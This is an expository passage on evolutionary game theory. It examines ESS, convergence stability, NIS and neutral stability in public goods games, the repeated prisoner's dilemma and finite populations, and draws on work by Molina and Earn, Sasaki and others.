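Suppose four players each receive 20 if they contribute at least 40 in total. If each contributes 10, each earns 10. If one player contributes less, the project fails and that player earns at most 0, while a player who contributes more wastes the excess. Contributing 10 is therefore a strict Nash equilibrium and a global ESS. As Deng and Chu point out, many unequal divisions of the 40 would also be equilibria for a fixed group. In random groups, though, players cannot know who should contribute more and who less, so the equal share is the natural candidate.

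The benefit jumps, so second derivatives don't help, but the tests are easy to apply directly. If everyone contributes 9, the project fails and each loses 9. A mutant who contributes 9.5 still falls short and loses 9.5, while one who contributes 8.5 loses only 8.5. Small steps therefore take contributions away from the threshold and down to zero. A mutant who contributes the equal share of 10 loses 10, so it cannot invade either. A mutant who contributes more than 9 gains only if it covers the whole shortfall, by contributing 13 or a little more.

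If everyone contributes 11, by contrast, a mutant at 10.9 or at 10 does better than the residents. Populations that contribute more than the equal share evolve towards it, but those that contribute less evolve away from it. The equal share is neither convergence stable nor an NIS.

The equal share withstands a small proportion of mutants of any kind. If a proportion ε contributes nothing, the other three members of a resident's group all contribute with probability (1 − ε)³, so residents average 20(1 − ε)³ − 10 and non-contributors get nothing. Residents do better when ε is below about 21 per cent. Mutants who contribute slightly too much can rescue groups that contain someone who contributes too little, but when mutants are few, such rescues are too rare to make up for the failures. The equal share is therefore strongly uninvadable but not evolutionarily robust, like demanding half in the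 Nash demand game. Contributing nothing passes every test in this game, since no single player would pay 40 to receive 20.

Deng and Chu reached a similar conclusion by a different method. They reserve the term ESS for strategies that are also convergence stable, and they replaced the jump with a series of increasingly steep smooth curves. Each curve has a convergence stable contribution just above an unstable one, and both approach the threshold as the curve steepens. The range below the stable contribution from which populations return to it therefore shrinks to zero.

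They call the resulting ESS "fragile". In their simulation, a small group of non-contributors was enough to bring the whole population down to zero. The size of the group needed depends on the surplus. If the completed project in the four-player game is worth 11 to each player instead of 20, the barrier against non-contributors falls from 21 per cent to about 3 per cent.

### Sigmoid benefits

Deng and Chu argue that many benefits follow an S-shaped, or *sigmoid*, curve, with increasing returns at first and diminishing returns later. For example, a public library needs a certain amount of money before it can open. Donations close to that point make the most difference, and later ones still help, but less. Deng and Chu found that contributing more than half of one's endowment can be an ESS in such a game if the return is high enough. At lower returns, only contributing nothing is an ESS.

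With a linear cost, a sigmoid benefit curve typically has two singular contributions. The lower one, where returns are still increasing, fails all three local tests, while the upper one, where returns are diminishing, passes them all. *Evolutionary dynamics of continuous public goods games in structured populations* (2025) reports the same pairing of an ESS with a repellor for intermediate thresholds, and a single ESS for a low threshold.

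Molina and Earn (2016), in *Evolutionary stability in continuous nonlinear public goods games*, asked when the upper contribution is a global ESS. They measure contributions by their cost, so that C(x) = x, and set the benefit of a total of zero to zero. Their theorem requires only that the benefit B is continuous and that there are two totals, s₁ and s₂, with the following property. An extra unit returns more than it costs to its contributor when the total is between s₁ and s₂, and less than it costs anywhere else. The outcome then depends on whether one player would pay for s₂ alone:

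- If B(s₂) ≥ s₂, the benefit is large enough to justify doing so. The equal share s₂/n is then the only ESS.
- If B(s₂) < s₂, contributing nothing is an ESS. The equal share is an ESS as well exactly when B(s₂) − B((n − 1)s₂/n) > s₂/n.

The last inequality means that a player who withdraws its share from an otherwise complete group loses more benefit than it saves in cost. If the others contribute s₂/n each and a player raises its contribution from zero, its payoff may fall at first, while the total is below s₁. It then rises until the total reaches s₂, and falls again. The payoff can therefore peak only at zero and at the equal share, so no other distant mutant needs checking.

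Molina and Earn also prove that every ESS in these games is convergently stable. Their definition is stronger than convergence stability because it requires that all mutants between the residents and the ESS can invade, including a mutant at the ESS itself, so it includes the NIS inequality. The duet equilibrium of 0.5 is convergence stable but would fail their definition. Their theorem does not cover this equilibrium because the cost of practice is not linear. Measuring practice by its cost would make the cost linear, but the theorem still would not apply because the benefit would then depend on how the two musicians divide the total cost.

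Their main example has groups of six and the benefit

B(s) = 100/(2 + e^(10 − 0.2s)),

less a constant of about 0.005 that makes B(0) zero. The marginal benefit equals the marginal cost at totals of about 36.2 and 56.9, which correspond to individual contributions of 6.0 and 9.5. Since B(56.9) is only 44.4, nobody would provide that total alone, and contributing nothing is an ESS. When everyone contributes 9.5, each earns 34.9, and a player who withdraws earns 27.1, so 9.5 is an ESS too. A uniform population evolves by small steps to 9.5 if it starts above 6.0, and to zero if it starts below.

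In a second theorem, Molina and Earn let mutants make up any proportion of the population. Mutants could become common by chance, through the arrival of a group of migrants, or during a temporary environmental change that favours them. Molina and Earn prove that the equal share beats every sufficiently similar contribution at any proportion of mutants, as expected of a local ESS that is also an NIS.

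A population of players who contribute 9.5 can recover from a large invasion by distant mutants who contribute nothing, but only up to a limit. Each type's payoff depends on how many contributors are in its group. Averaged over all possible groups of six, contributors do better as long as non-contributors make up less than about 38 per cent of the population.

If players can choose only between those two contributions, the game is of the kind that Archetti (2018) classifies in *How to Analyze Models of Nonlinear Public Goods*, where each player either pays a fixed cost or does not. Depending on the cost, a sigmoid benefit can lead to no contributors, all contributors or a stable mixture, and sometimes to two of these outcomes with a tipping point between them. Here either everybody or nobody ends up contributing, and the tipping point is at 62 per cent contributors.

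### Locally stable but not globally

An equilibrium can pass every local test and still lose to a single distant mutant. If the curve stays the same but the number in the numerator, which sets the scale of the benefit, drops from 100 to 60, and the players meet in pairs, the upper singular total is about 53.1, so each player contributes about 26.6. Returns are diminishing there and the cost is linear, so this contribution is a local ESS, a CSS and an NIS. By Molina and Earn's second theorem, it also beats similar contributions, whatever their share of the population.

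Yet each player contributes 26.6 and receives a benefit of 23.7, for a payoff of −2.9. A mutant that contributes nothing receives 0.5 from its partner's contribution, so it invades. So does any mutant that contributes less than about 4.1. The contribution of 26.6 is therefore not a global ESS, so it is neither strongly uninvadable nor evolutionarily robust.

The slope and curvature at 26.6 do not show this, because a player who contributes slightly less reduces the benefit by more than it saves. Only a player who contributes almost nothing avoids the loss.

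Group size can make the difference. With a linear cost, the singular total is the same for any number of players, so larger groups divide the same bill among more people:

| group size | contribution of each | payoff | payoff from withdrawing | global ESS? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 26.6 | −2.9 | 0.5 | no |
| 3 | 17.7 | 6.0 | 2.9 | yes |
| 6 | 8.9 | 14.8 | 11.7 | yes |

Molina and Earn prove that, for a given benefit curve, the equal share is always an ESS in large enough groups. This is compatible with the usual view that cooperation is harder in large groups, because the type of good is different. Here each member receives B(s) however many others use the good, as with the light from a street lamp. In the linear game, the members divide the pool, so each contributor gets back a smaller part of its contribution in a larger group.

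A pair could reach the losing equilibrium naturally. Suppose the scale is initially 100. Two players each contribute about 28.4 and earn 15.9, while a player who withdrew would earn only 1.3, so the contribution is a global ESS. If the good then becomes less valuable and the scale drops to 60, players who adjust in small steps reduce their contributions to 26.6 and stop there. They lose 2.9 per meeting, although everyone would be better off if nobody contributed.

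For pairs, the upper contribution stops being a global ESS when the scale falls below about 68. It still passes the local tests until the scale falls to 40, where the two singular contributions meet and disappear. Between those values, the prediction depends on which mutants can arise. If contributions change only through small mutations, the population stays at the upper contribution. Molina and Earn recommend the global test where players make flexible decisions, because someone who can choose any contribution will eventually try contributing nothing.

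## Which equilibrium fails every test?

Almost every strategy so far has been a single number. But people who decide how much to give to a public good can often also decide whether to take part, and the two choices then evolve together. In *Unchecked strategy diversification and collapse in continuous voluntary public good games*, Sasaki, Brännström and colleagues (2015) studied such a game and found a Nash equilibrium that fails every test in the family, although simulated populations repeatedly settle around it. With two traits, selection can make a population cycle, and at this equilibrium every mutant does exactly as well as the residents.

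### Tests for several traits

Let a strategy be a pair of traits, x = (x₁, x₂), and write x·z for x₁z₁ + x₂z₂. The second derivatives π11 and π12 become matrices. Each entry of π12 measures how one of the opponent's traits changes the marginal return on one of the player's own. Where a single-trait condition requires a number to be negative, the corresponding matrix M must be *negative definite*, meaning that d·Md < 0 for every direction d, so the single-trait condition holds along every line through x*.

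Cressman and colleagues rescale the traits so that, close to a typical strict equilibrium at 0, the payoff is

π(x,z) = −x·x + x·Bz,

where the matrix B contains all the interactions between players. A mutant x earns −x·x among residents at 0, so 0 is an ESS whatever B is. It is an NIS if d·Bd < d·d in every direction, and small steps lead to it along every line if d·Bd < 2d·d.

Now let the only non-zero entry of B be a 10 off the diagonal, so that

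π(x,z) = −x₁² − x₂² + 10x₁z₂.

For example, x₁ could be how insistently people ask their neighbours for help, and x₂ how readily they give it, both measured relative to custom. Departing from custom is a disadvantage, but asking more benefits a person if the neighbours give more. In the direction (1, 1), d·Bd is 10 and d·d is 2, so 0 fails both conditions.

As in the earlier two-trait example, whether a population nevertheless evolves to 0 depends on which mutations occur. Suppose everyone is at (0.1, 0.1) and each mutation changes only one trait. A mutant that gives slightly less always gains, because giving benefits only others. Individuals evolve to ask more insistently at first, while their neighbours are still generous, and then less insistently as their neighbours give less. Under the canonical equation with equally variable mutations, the asking trait x₁ rises from 0.1 to about 0.22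 before it declines, and both traits evolve to 0.

If mutations always change how much people ask and how much they give by the same amount, the population moves away from 0 instead. A mutant at (0.11, 0.11) gains 0.0100 from asking more and loses 0.0042 by departing further from custom, so it invades. A mutant at (0.09, 0.09) fails to invade.

For intermediate cases, let ρ be the correlation between a mutation's effects on the two traits. The canonical equation becomes

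dx₁/dt = −2x₁ + (10 − 2ρ)x₂,
dx₂/dt = −2ρx₁ + (10ρ − 2)x₂.

The matrix of coefficients has determinant 4(1 − ρ²), which is positive, so stability depends on its trace, 10ρ − 4. The population evolves to 0 if ρ is below 0.4 and away from it if ρ is above 0.4. With a general entry b in place of 10, the threshold is 4/b. If b is positive but below 4, the threshold exceeds 1, so no correlation can make 0 a repeller. Cressman and colleagues reserve the term CSS for an ESS that attracts populations under every constant pattern of mutation. By that standard, 0 is a CSS when b is 3 but not when b is 10.

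The correlation does not affect whether mutants can invade a population already at 0. Even the mutants that are hardest to resist, those that deviate equally in both traits, fail as long as their share is below 20 per cent. Strategy 0 is therefore strongly uninvadable for every ρ. Débarre, Nuismer and Doebeli (2014), in *Multidimensional (Co)Evolutionary Stability*, found more generally that genetic correlations can affect convergence stability but not resistance to invasion.

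They also found that equilibria tend to become less stable as the number of traits grows, even without correlations. One reason is that each additional trait adds another possible source of instability. If each of ten unrelated traits had a 90 per cent chance of being stable, all ten would be stable only about 35 per cent of the time. Interactions between traits reduce stability further.

### Can evolution reach an equilibrium whatever mutations occur?

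*Multidimensional convergence stability* (Leimar, 2009) distinguishes two strict forms of convergence stability. A singular strategy is *strongly convergence stable* if it attracts populations under the canonical equation whatever the genetic correlations, even if these change gradually as the population evolves. It is *absolutely convergence stable* if every sequence of small successful mutations leads to it.

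The stricter definition goes back to a thought experiment in Leimar (2001), in *Evolutionary Change and Darwinian Demons*. An imaginary demon controls which mutants arise, while selection still decides which of them succeed. Consider the payoff

π(x,z) = −x·x + x₁z₂ − x₂z₁.

The two interaction terms cancel when a player meets its own strategy, so d·Bd is zero and 0 passes all the tests along every line. But at a distance r from 0, selection pushes the population inwards with strength 2r and sideways with strength r. A small mutation succeeds if it moves the population less than half as far outwards as sideways. By supplying only such mutations, the demon can make the population spiral away from 0. Strategy 0 is therefore strongly but not absolutely convergence stable.

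Leimar concluded that, outside simplified models, games with several traits generally have no absolutely convergence stable equilibria, while a much larger proportion of equilibria are strongly convergence stable. The usual test for strong convergence stability is whether π11 + π12, the matrix of slopes of the selection gradient, is negative definite. Geritz, Metz and Rueffler (2016), in *Mutual invadability near evolutionarily singular strategies for multivariate traits*, observe that most published models with several traits seem to pass this test. The pattern may not extend to nature, since researchers may prefer models that are easy to analyse.

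Strong convergence stability also simplifies branching. With a single trait, a convergence stable strategy that mutants can invade always has neighbouring strategies that can coexist. With several traits, it may have no such neighbours, so a population can reach it and be open to invasion but unable to split. Geritz and colleagues prove that strong convergence stability, in its usual negative definite form, rules this out. They leave open whether a split always continues once it begins.

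### A public good that people can decline

In the voluntary public goods game, a strategy consists of an investment c between 0 and 1 and a probability p of taking part. Each of N randomly chosen people decides whether to take part. The participants play the linear public goods game with multiplier r. Anyone who stays out receives a fixed payoff σ, as does a lone participant.

Sasaki and colleagues mostly use N = 5, r = 3 and σ = 1. When all participants invest the same amount c, each earns 2c, from 0 if they invest nothing to 2 if they invest everything. Staying out earns σ = 1, so taking part is better if c is above one half.

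Whether investing is profitable depends on how many others take part. Each unit invested is worth three units in the pool, so its investor gets back 1.50 in a group of two, 1.00 in a group of three, 0.75 in a group of four and 0.60 in a group of five. Investing is therefore profitable when participation is low, because groups are then usually small, but at high participation it is better to let others invest, as in the compulsory game.

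A mutant that invests c′ and takes part with probability p′ among residents playing (c, p) earns

1 + 2(c − 0.5)[1 − (1 − p)⁴]p′ − (c′ − c)p′F(p).

The expression in square brackets is the probability that at least one of the other four takes part. F(p) is a participant's average net loss from investing one more unit. It is negative when p is above 0 but below about 0.539, and positive when p is higher.

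The singular strategy Q combines the investment at which taking part just breaks even with the participation rate at which investing just breaks even:

Q ≈ (0.5, 0.539).

When the residents play Q, both changing terms in the payoff formula are zero, so every mutant earns exactly 1, the same as the residents. Q is therefore a Nash equilibrium, but not a strict one, because no mutant does worse than the residents.

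Mixed equilibria usually have such ties, and Q is equivalent to one. Payoffs are linear in investments, so investing one half is equivalent to investing everything half the time and nothing otherwise. A player of Q thus in effect invests everything with probability 0.27, free-rides with probability 0.27 and stays out with probability 0.46. Every mutant also ties with the residents at the mixed ESS of hawk–dove, but there the residents do better than any mutant when they meet that mutant. At Q, this is true for only some mutants.

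A higher outside payoff σ raises the investment at Q, and a higher multiplier r lowers it. Participation at Q rises with r and falls with group size. If r is 2 or less, Q does not exist, because even in a group of two an investor gets back no more than it invested. Participation then eventually falls to zero.

### Why populations circle Q

If mutations in the two traits are independent and equally variable, a population in which everyone plays (c, p) evolves according to

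dc/dt = −pF(p),
dp/dt = 2(c − 0.5)[1 − (1 − p)⁴].

Suppose both traits start above their values at Q. Participation rises because taking part is worthwhile, but investment falls because groups are large. Once investment drops below one half, people begin to withdraw. Groups shrink until investing is advantageous again. Investment recovers, and participation then rises again.

Sasaki and colleagues proved that near Q these paths are closed loops. Dividing both rates by the expression in square brackets changes the speed of evolution but not its path. The rate for c then depends only on p, and the rate for p only on c. As a result, a quantity of the form G(p) + L(c) stays constant along each path and has its minimum at Q. A population that starts close to Q neither approaches it nor leaves, so Q is not convergence stable.

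Paths further out leave the line p = 0 at an investment above one half, travel around Q and end back on the line at an investment below one half.

Correlated mutations open up the loops. Close to Q, the equations are approximately

dc/dt = −0.53(p − 0.539) and dp/dt = 1.91(c − 0.5).

If the mutational effects on the two traits have covariance k, the trace of the resulting system is (1.91 − 0.53)k = 1.38k. The population spirals away from Q when mutations that increase investment also tend to increase participation, and towards it when they tend to reduce participation. Q is therefore not strongly convergence stable either.

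### Can Q invade its neighbours?

A rare player of Q among residents at (c, p) earns more than they do by

(c − 0.5){2[1 − (1 − p)⁴](0.539 − p) + 0.539F(p)}.

Close to Q, the expression in square brackets is about 0.955 and F(p) is about 0.987(p − 0.539), so the advantage is approximately

−1.38(c − 0.5)(p − 0.539).

The product is positive when both traits of the residents are above those of Q or both are below. In either case Q cannot invade. It can invade when one trait is above and the other below:

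| residents' investment and participation | residents earn | a lone player of Q earns | can Q invade? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 0.6 | 1.117 | 1.108 | no |
| 0.4 and 0.6 | 0.883 | 0.892 | yes |
| 0.4 and 0.5 | 0.906 | 0.901 | no |
| 0.6 and 0.5 | 1.094 | 1.099 | yes |

In the first row, the residents invest enough to make taking part profitable, and a player of Q takes part less often than they do. It saves a little by investing less, but not enough to make up for the games it misses. In the third row, taking part loses money, and a player of Q does it more often. (Sasaki and colleagues describe the regions correctly in one sentence and the wrong way round in another, but their payoff formula gives the result above.)

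The strategies that Q cannot invade can also displace it. If everyone plays Q, a lone mutant at (0.6, 0.6) does as well as the residents, but several such mutants sometimes meet each other and then do better. Their advantage is about 0.0009 when they make up a tenth of the population and approaches 0.0086 as they take over.

Sasaki and colleagues' analysis of two competing strategies explains this. If one strategy invests more and takes part more often than the other, its relative payoff rises as it becomes more common. Against Q, its advantage starts at zero, so it is positive at every share above zero. The same holds for a mutant that invests less and takes part less often. As it spreads, the other participants invest less, so staying out becomes better than taking part, and the mutant stays out more often than Q players do.

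### Every test in turn

The game's only other singular strategies are the points on the line p = 0. They are all singular because nobody takes part, so the investments that people would have made don't matter. A lone mutant that tries to take part finds no partner and earns 1 like everyone else. Each point on the line is thus a Nash equilibrium where, as at Q, every mutant earns the same as the residents.

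| test | Q | a point on the line p = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| ESS | mutants at (0.6, 0.6) tie when alone and gain once there are a few | mutants that invest more than one half gain once they can meet |
| CSS | not a local ESS, and nearby populations circle it | not a local ESS, and neighbours on the line stay where they are |
| NIS | cannot invade residents with both traits higher or both lower | earns the same as residents elsewhere on the line |
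| strong uninvadability | any small share of mutants at (0.6, 0.6) earns more than the average | any small share of mutants that invest more than one half and take part earns more than the average |
| evolutionary robustness | not strongly uninvadable | not strongly uninvadable |

Points on the line with investments below one half are somewhat more secure than they appear in the table. All nearby mutants that take part would invest less than one half, so they would lose by meeting one another. Such a point is still not a local ESS, because a mutant that also stays out but would have invested a different amount always earns the same. A population can therefore drift along the line until its members would invest more than one half if they took part. Nearby mutants that do take part can then invade.

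The line depends on the rule that a lone participant cannot play. Sasaki and colleagues also considered a version in which a lone participant keeps r times its own investment. A mutant that invests more than one half then gains immediately, so the points on the line are no longer Nash equilibria. The behaviour around Q does not change qualitatively.

Failing every test is not unusual. In the quadratic game with a = 1 and b = 0, strategy 0 also fails them all, but selection there favours any mutant, so the population soon moves away from 0. At Q there is no selection until some variation appears.

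### The simulations

Sasaki and colleagues simulated 10,000 individuals who occasionally copied others with higher payoffs. After an update, there was a 0.1 per cent chance that both traits changed, typically by about 0.005. In one run everyone began at (0, 0), neither investing nor taking part.

At first, would-be investments drifted freely while participation stayed close to zero. Once the average investment reached about one half, mutants that invested more and took part spread rapidly. The population then circled Q, sometimes returning to the line p = 0 and starting again. After about 70,000 steps it was very close to Q, although the equations for independent mutations predict closed loops.

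Small but finite mutations explain the difference. On the parts of the loop where one trait is above its value at Q and the other below, similar strategies can coexist, but only if the one that invests more takes part less often. This creates a negative correlation between the traits, which tends to move the population onto inner loops.

Sasaki and colleagues proved that, in a population containing several strategies whose combined effect on others is the same as Q's, Q is stable exactly when the covariance between investment and participation is negative. Suppose participation rises slightly above 0.539, so that investing loses money and heavy investors lose the most by taking part. If the covariance is negative, heavy investors take part less than others, so the average member of the population invests more than the average participant and is better off taking part less. Participation therefore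 falls back towards 0.539. By the same reasoning, participation moves further away if the covariance is positive.

Near Q, the population spread out along a diagonal instead of settling on a single strategy. At one end were heavy investors who rarely took part, and at the other were light investors who often did. Nothing prevented this spread, because every strategy earned the same while the population's combined effect stayed equal to that of Q.

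The cloud lasted as long as the correlation remained negative. Around step 114,500, the cluster of heavy investors with low participation happened to die out. The correlation among the remaining strategies was no longer negative, so selection resumed and the population quickly contracted to nearly a single strategy. It often ended up far enough from Q to start circling again.

In another run, which started with everyone at Q, the cloud split into two clusters. One evolved to nearly full investment and the other to almost none, and the negative correlation lasted for more than 30,000 steps. When the low-investment cluster disappeared, the population contracted to a single strategy near Q within about a hundred steps. The split looks like evolutionary branching, but only chance drives its first stage, because mutants at Q have no advantage.

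### Ties in the repeated prisoner's dilemma

In the *prisoner's dilemma*, each of two players either cooperates or defects. Each scores more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both score more if both cooperate than if both defect. Let mutual cooperation give each player 3 points and mutual defection 1, while a lone defector gets 5 and its partner 0. Suppose the same pair plays again with probability 0.9 after each round, so they play ten rounds on average.

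*Tit-for-tat* cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move. Against two unconditional strategies, the expected total payoffs to the row player are:

| | against tit-for-tat | against always cooperate | against always defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| tit-for-tat | 30 | 30 | 9 |
| always cooperate | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| always defect | 14 | 50 | 10 |

Among players of tit-for-tat, a defector gains 2 in the first round but loses far more in later rounds. But a player who always cooperates behaves like the residents and earns the same as they do, whatever its share of the population. Tit-for-tat is therefore not an ESS. According to *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Selten and Hammerstein established in 1984 that no strategy in this game is an ESS.

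Tit-for-tat does satisfy the weaker condition of *neutral stability*, which requires a strategy to do at least as well as any single mutant strategy when the mutants are rare enough. In pairwise games, the definition replaces the strict inequality in Maynard Smith and Price's stability condition with "at least as large as". Any mutant that ties with tit-for-tat here must keep cooperating with it, and so earns 30. Two players of the same mutant strategy cannot average more than 30 against each other, so the mutants never gain an advantage by meeting.

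Q fails even this weaker test because a mutant at (0.6, 0.6) ties with it only while the mutant is vanishingly rare, whereas tit-for-tat and always cooperate tie at every share. The points on the line p = 0 fail for the same reason.

Drift can still leave a neutrally stable strategy open to invasion. If always cooperate drifts up to a share q of a tit-for-tat population, a rare defector earns 14 + 36q, which exceeds the residents' 30 when q is above 44 per cent. Always defect can then invade, although it could not invade a population of tit-for-tat alone. *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* calls this an *indirect invasion*, in which the spread of a neutral mutant lets another mutant invade.

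Defection is vulnerable in the same way. Suspicious tit-for-tat, which defects first and then copies its opponent's last move, earns the same as always defect in a population of the two. If its share drifts above about 7 per cent, ordinary tit-for-tat can invade, because the two versions of tit-for-tat take turns cooperating and defecting when they meet.

*In and out of equilibrium I* (García and van Veelen, 2016) showed that this problem is general. In repeated games with a conflict between individual and collective interests, and a high enough chance of another round, every equilibrium has a neutral mutant that can drift in and give some other strategy an advantage. The repeated prisoner's dilemma has infinitely many neutrally stable strategies, but a population can eventually leave each of them.

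### When a whole set is stable

Some ties in payoff are harmless. Suppose two routes to work are equally quick, all others are slower, and traffic makes no difference. Neither of the two quickest routes is an ESS, because a commuter who takes the other does just as well. But drift between them can never help a slower route spread.

Evolutionarily stable sets cover such cases. *Evolutionarily stable sets* (Schlag and Balkenborg, 2001) defines them using payoff comparisons like those for an ESS. In a pairwise game, an evolutionarily stable set is a closed set of Nash equilibria that meets a condition on mutants. If a mutant earns as much against a member of the set as that member earns against itself, the member must earn at least as much against the mutant as the mutant earns against itself, and strictly more if the mutant lies outside the set. The two quick routes, together with all ways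 of randomising between them, form such a set.

No such set can contain tit-for-tat, because it would also have to contain always cooperate, which always ties with tit-for-tat but is not even a Nash equilibrium. No such set can contain Q or the line p = 0 either, because some of the mutants that tie with them go on to earn more. These are the only equilibria of the voluntary game in which everyone plays the same strategy, so none of them passes even when the test is widened from single strategies to sets.

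A single strategy is *robust against indirect invasions* if neither it nor any strategy reachable from it through a chain of ties gives a mutant an advantage. According to *Robustness against indirect invasions*, a strategy has this property exactly when it belongs to a minimal evolutionarily stable set, which consists of the strategy and everything reachable from it through ties. The condition is weaker than being an ESS and stronger than neutral stability. Narang and Shaiju, in *Robustness Against Indirect Invasions in Asymmetric Games*, report that Hingu generalised the result to continuous strategies, and they extend it to games in which the players have different roles.

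Neutral stability is a weaker guarantee, but Bomze and Weibull (1995) show in *Does Neutral Stability Imply Lyapunov Stability?* that in pairwise games, a population that starts close to a neutrally stable strategy stays close under the replicator equation. Beyond pairwise games, even an ESS may lack this protection, so they propose strong unbeatability as the condition that provides it. For populations with infinitely many possible strategies, *Evolutionary Games on Infinite Strategy Sets* (2023) defines a neutrally stable population state and a global version that compares it with every other population.

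None of these conditions specifies how long drift takes. *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* points out that cooperation emerged in simulations limited to 1,000 generations, but that these were too short to check whether it would collapse. Longer runs, of up to 90,000 generations in one case, show cycles of cooperation and defection. The level of cooperation depends heavily on which mutations arise and how often, because these determine how soon drift allows the population to leave each equilibrium.

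## Do the concepts hold in finite or structured populations?

Nearly all the earlier tests assume an infinite population, in which a single mutant has no effect on anyone else's average payoff. They also assume that players meet at random, so mutants are no more likely than residents to meet other mutants. Neither assumption holds in a village of 200 people who deal mostly with relatives and neighbours.

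### One mutant among N − 1 residents

Suppose that one individual in a population of N plays y, the rest play x, and everyone meets everyone else equally often. The mutant never meets itself, so it meets only residents. Each resident meets the mutant once in every N − 1 meetings. The mutant therefore earns less than the residents when

π(y,x) < [π(x,y) + (N − 2)π(x,x)]/(N − 1).

In a large population, π(x,y) has almost no weight, and the condition is the same as for a strict Nash equilibrium. In a small population, a mutant can gain an advantage by harming the residents, or lose one by helping them, even if its own payoff stays the same. When N is 2, the condition depends only on which of the two gets the higher payoff when they meet.

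Contributing to a public good helps competitors, so stable contributions are lower in small populations. If groups of n form at random, a given resident is in the mutant's group with probability (n − 1)/(N − 1), and then receives the same extra benefit as the mutant. Molina and Earn (2021), in *On inferring evolutionary stability in finite populations using infinite population models*, give the resulting condition for a singular contribution:

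[(N − n)/(N − 1)] B′(nx) = C′(x).

In the earlier four-player game with benefit 4√s and a cost of 1 per unit, the stable contribution was 1. It falls to 0.94 in a population of 100 and to 0.44 in a population of 10. If the population consists of a single group, whoever contributes least always does best, and contributions fall to zero.

### The chance of taking over

In an unlimited population, mutants that earn less than the residents die out while they are still rare. In a finite population, they may become common by luck and then begin to earn more. Nowak, Sasaki and colleagues (2004), in *Emergence of cooperation and evolutionary stability in finite populations*, therefore proposed a finite-population version of the ESS, written ESS_N, with two conditions:

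- a single mutant earns less than the residents;
- the probability that its descendants take over the whole population is below 1/N.

In the model of Nowak and colleagues, individuals reproduce one at a time, with probability proportional to their fitness, and each offspring replaces a randomly chosen individual. A mutation with no effect on fitness would take over a population of N individuals with probability 1/N, because one individual's descendants eventually replace all the others and each individual is equally likely to be that ancestor.

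When payoffs have only a slight effect on fitness and the population is large, the second condition requires an invasion barrier above one third. Most mutant lineages die out early, so payoffs matter more when mutants are rare. The residents' payoff advantage when there are i mutants in a population of N is weighted in proportion to N − i, and the average mutant share with these weights is about one third.

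In the quadratic game with a = −1 and b above 1, the barrier is 1/b. Strategy 0 therefore resists takeover if b is below 3, but it is convergence stable only if b is below 2. With b = 2.5, strategy 0 resists takeover even though small steps lead away from it. With b = 4, it is an ESS but does not resist takeover.

The repeated prisoner's dilemma is another example. With the payoffs used earlier, a single tit-for-tat player among 99 defectors earns 9, while the defectors average about 10.04. But the barrier is only 1/17, or about 6 per cent, and the formula of Nowak and colleagues implies that weak selection favours tit-for-tat replacing always defect in any population of four or more. When selection is stronger, tit-for-tat has the best chance at intermediate population sizes, because helping a competitor is too great a disadvantage in very small populations and selection against the first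 few cooperators is too strong in very large ones.

In small populations, being an ESS in the original sense is neither necessary nor sufficient for being an ESS_N. In one example, strategy B earns more than strategy A against either opponent, yet only A is an ESS_N in populations of up to 17. Both strategies are ESS_N in populations of 18 to 21, and only B is in populations of 22 or more. In large populations, the original ESS conditions are necessary but not sufficient for a strategy to be an ESS_N.

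The result depends on whether one takes the limit of large populations or weak selection first. For fixed payoffs and a fixed strength of selection, a mutant's chance of replacing a strict Nash equilibrium falls to zero as the population grows. The one-third rule applies when selection is so weak that mutants can get past the barrier by chance. *Dynamical compatibility for finite and infinite population models used in genetics* (2025) examines when takeover probabilities agree with the replicator equation. A sharp jump in the takeover probability as the mutants' starting share changes suggests a barrier, and a flat stretch suggests a stable mixture.

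### When do infinite-population results carry over?

Molina and Earn asked whether a local ESS of an additive public goods game also resists takeover by mutants that differ only slightly from it. The answer can depend on the *selection process*, the rule that turns payoff differences into changes in numbers. They assume only that the type with the higher average payoff is expected to increase.

In a large population at a singular contribution, the mutants' lead is proportional to B″ − C″ when there is one mutant. It changes steadily as they spread, to (2n − 1)B″ − C″ when only one resident is left. The comparison with one resident left is the NIS test. The takeover tests therefore fit among the earlier ones:

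| test in a large population | condition |
|---|---|
| one mutant earns less (local ESS) | B″ < C″ |
| takeover opposed under symmetric birth–death processes | (2n + 1)B″/3 < C″ |
| convergence stable | nB″ < C″ |
| takeover opposed under every selection process (for a local ESS) | (2n − 1)B″ < C″ |

In symmetric birth–death processes, one individual at a time replaces another. The condition for these processes follows from Molina and Earn's formula for the takeover probability, and when n = 2 it is again the one-third rule.

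Molina and Earn prove that if a local ESS passes the last test, it has a counterpart in every sufficiently large finite population that resists takeover under any selection process. Mutants then earn less than residents, however many mutants there are. If (2n − 1)B″ exceeds C″, mutants earn more than residents once they are common enough. Some selection processes then favour their takeover and others oppose it, whatever the population size.

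With diminishing returns, every local ESS, including the equal share in Molina and Earn's earlier theorem, passes the last test, so the infinite-population result carries over for small mutations. The duet equilibrium, where B″ = 2 and C″ = 5, resists takeover under symmetric birth–death processes because C″ is greater than 5B″/3 (about 3.3), but not under every process, because C″ is less than 3B″ (6).

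Molina and Earn also show that no population is large enough to be safe for all games. For each N, they construct a quadratic game whose ESS resists invasion in an unlimited population but not takeover in a population of N. For groups of five and N = 200, one such game has

B(s) = s² and C(x) = 1.0093x² + 2x.

The singular contribution is 0.2506 in an infinite population and 0.2571 in a population of 200. C″ is 2.019 and B″ is 2, so the infinite-population value is only just a local ESS. Its invasion barrier against small mutations is about 0.12 per cent, which is less than one individual in 200. In the finite population, a single mutant earns slightly less than the residents, but two mutants earn more.

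Simulations with ten million runs for each mutant strategy confirmed that such mutants take over more often than one time in 200. The advantage is small. Under the formula, a mutant whose contribution differs from the residents' by 0.01 takes over with probability 0.0051 instead of 0.0050.

Small steps would not have led a population to this equilibrium anyway, because nB″ is 10, far above C″. Molina and Earn did not test for convergence stability, and did not consider distant mutants or several kinds of mutant at once. But as the table shows, a CSS in a large population always resists takeover by small mutations under symmetric birth–death processes.

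### Luck can break a tie

In an infinite hawk–dove population, selection favours neither a population of individuals who all randomise nor an even mixture of pure Hawks and pure Doves over the other. In a finite population, chance keeps moving the frequency of Hawk away from one half, and individuals who randomise then earn more than the average until the frequency returns to one half.

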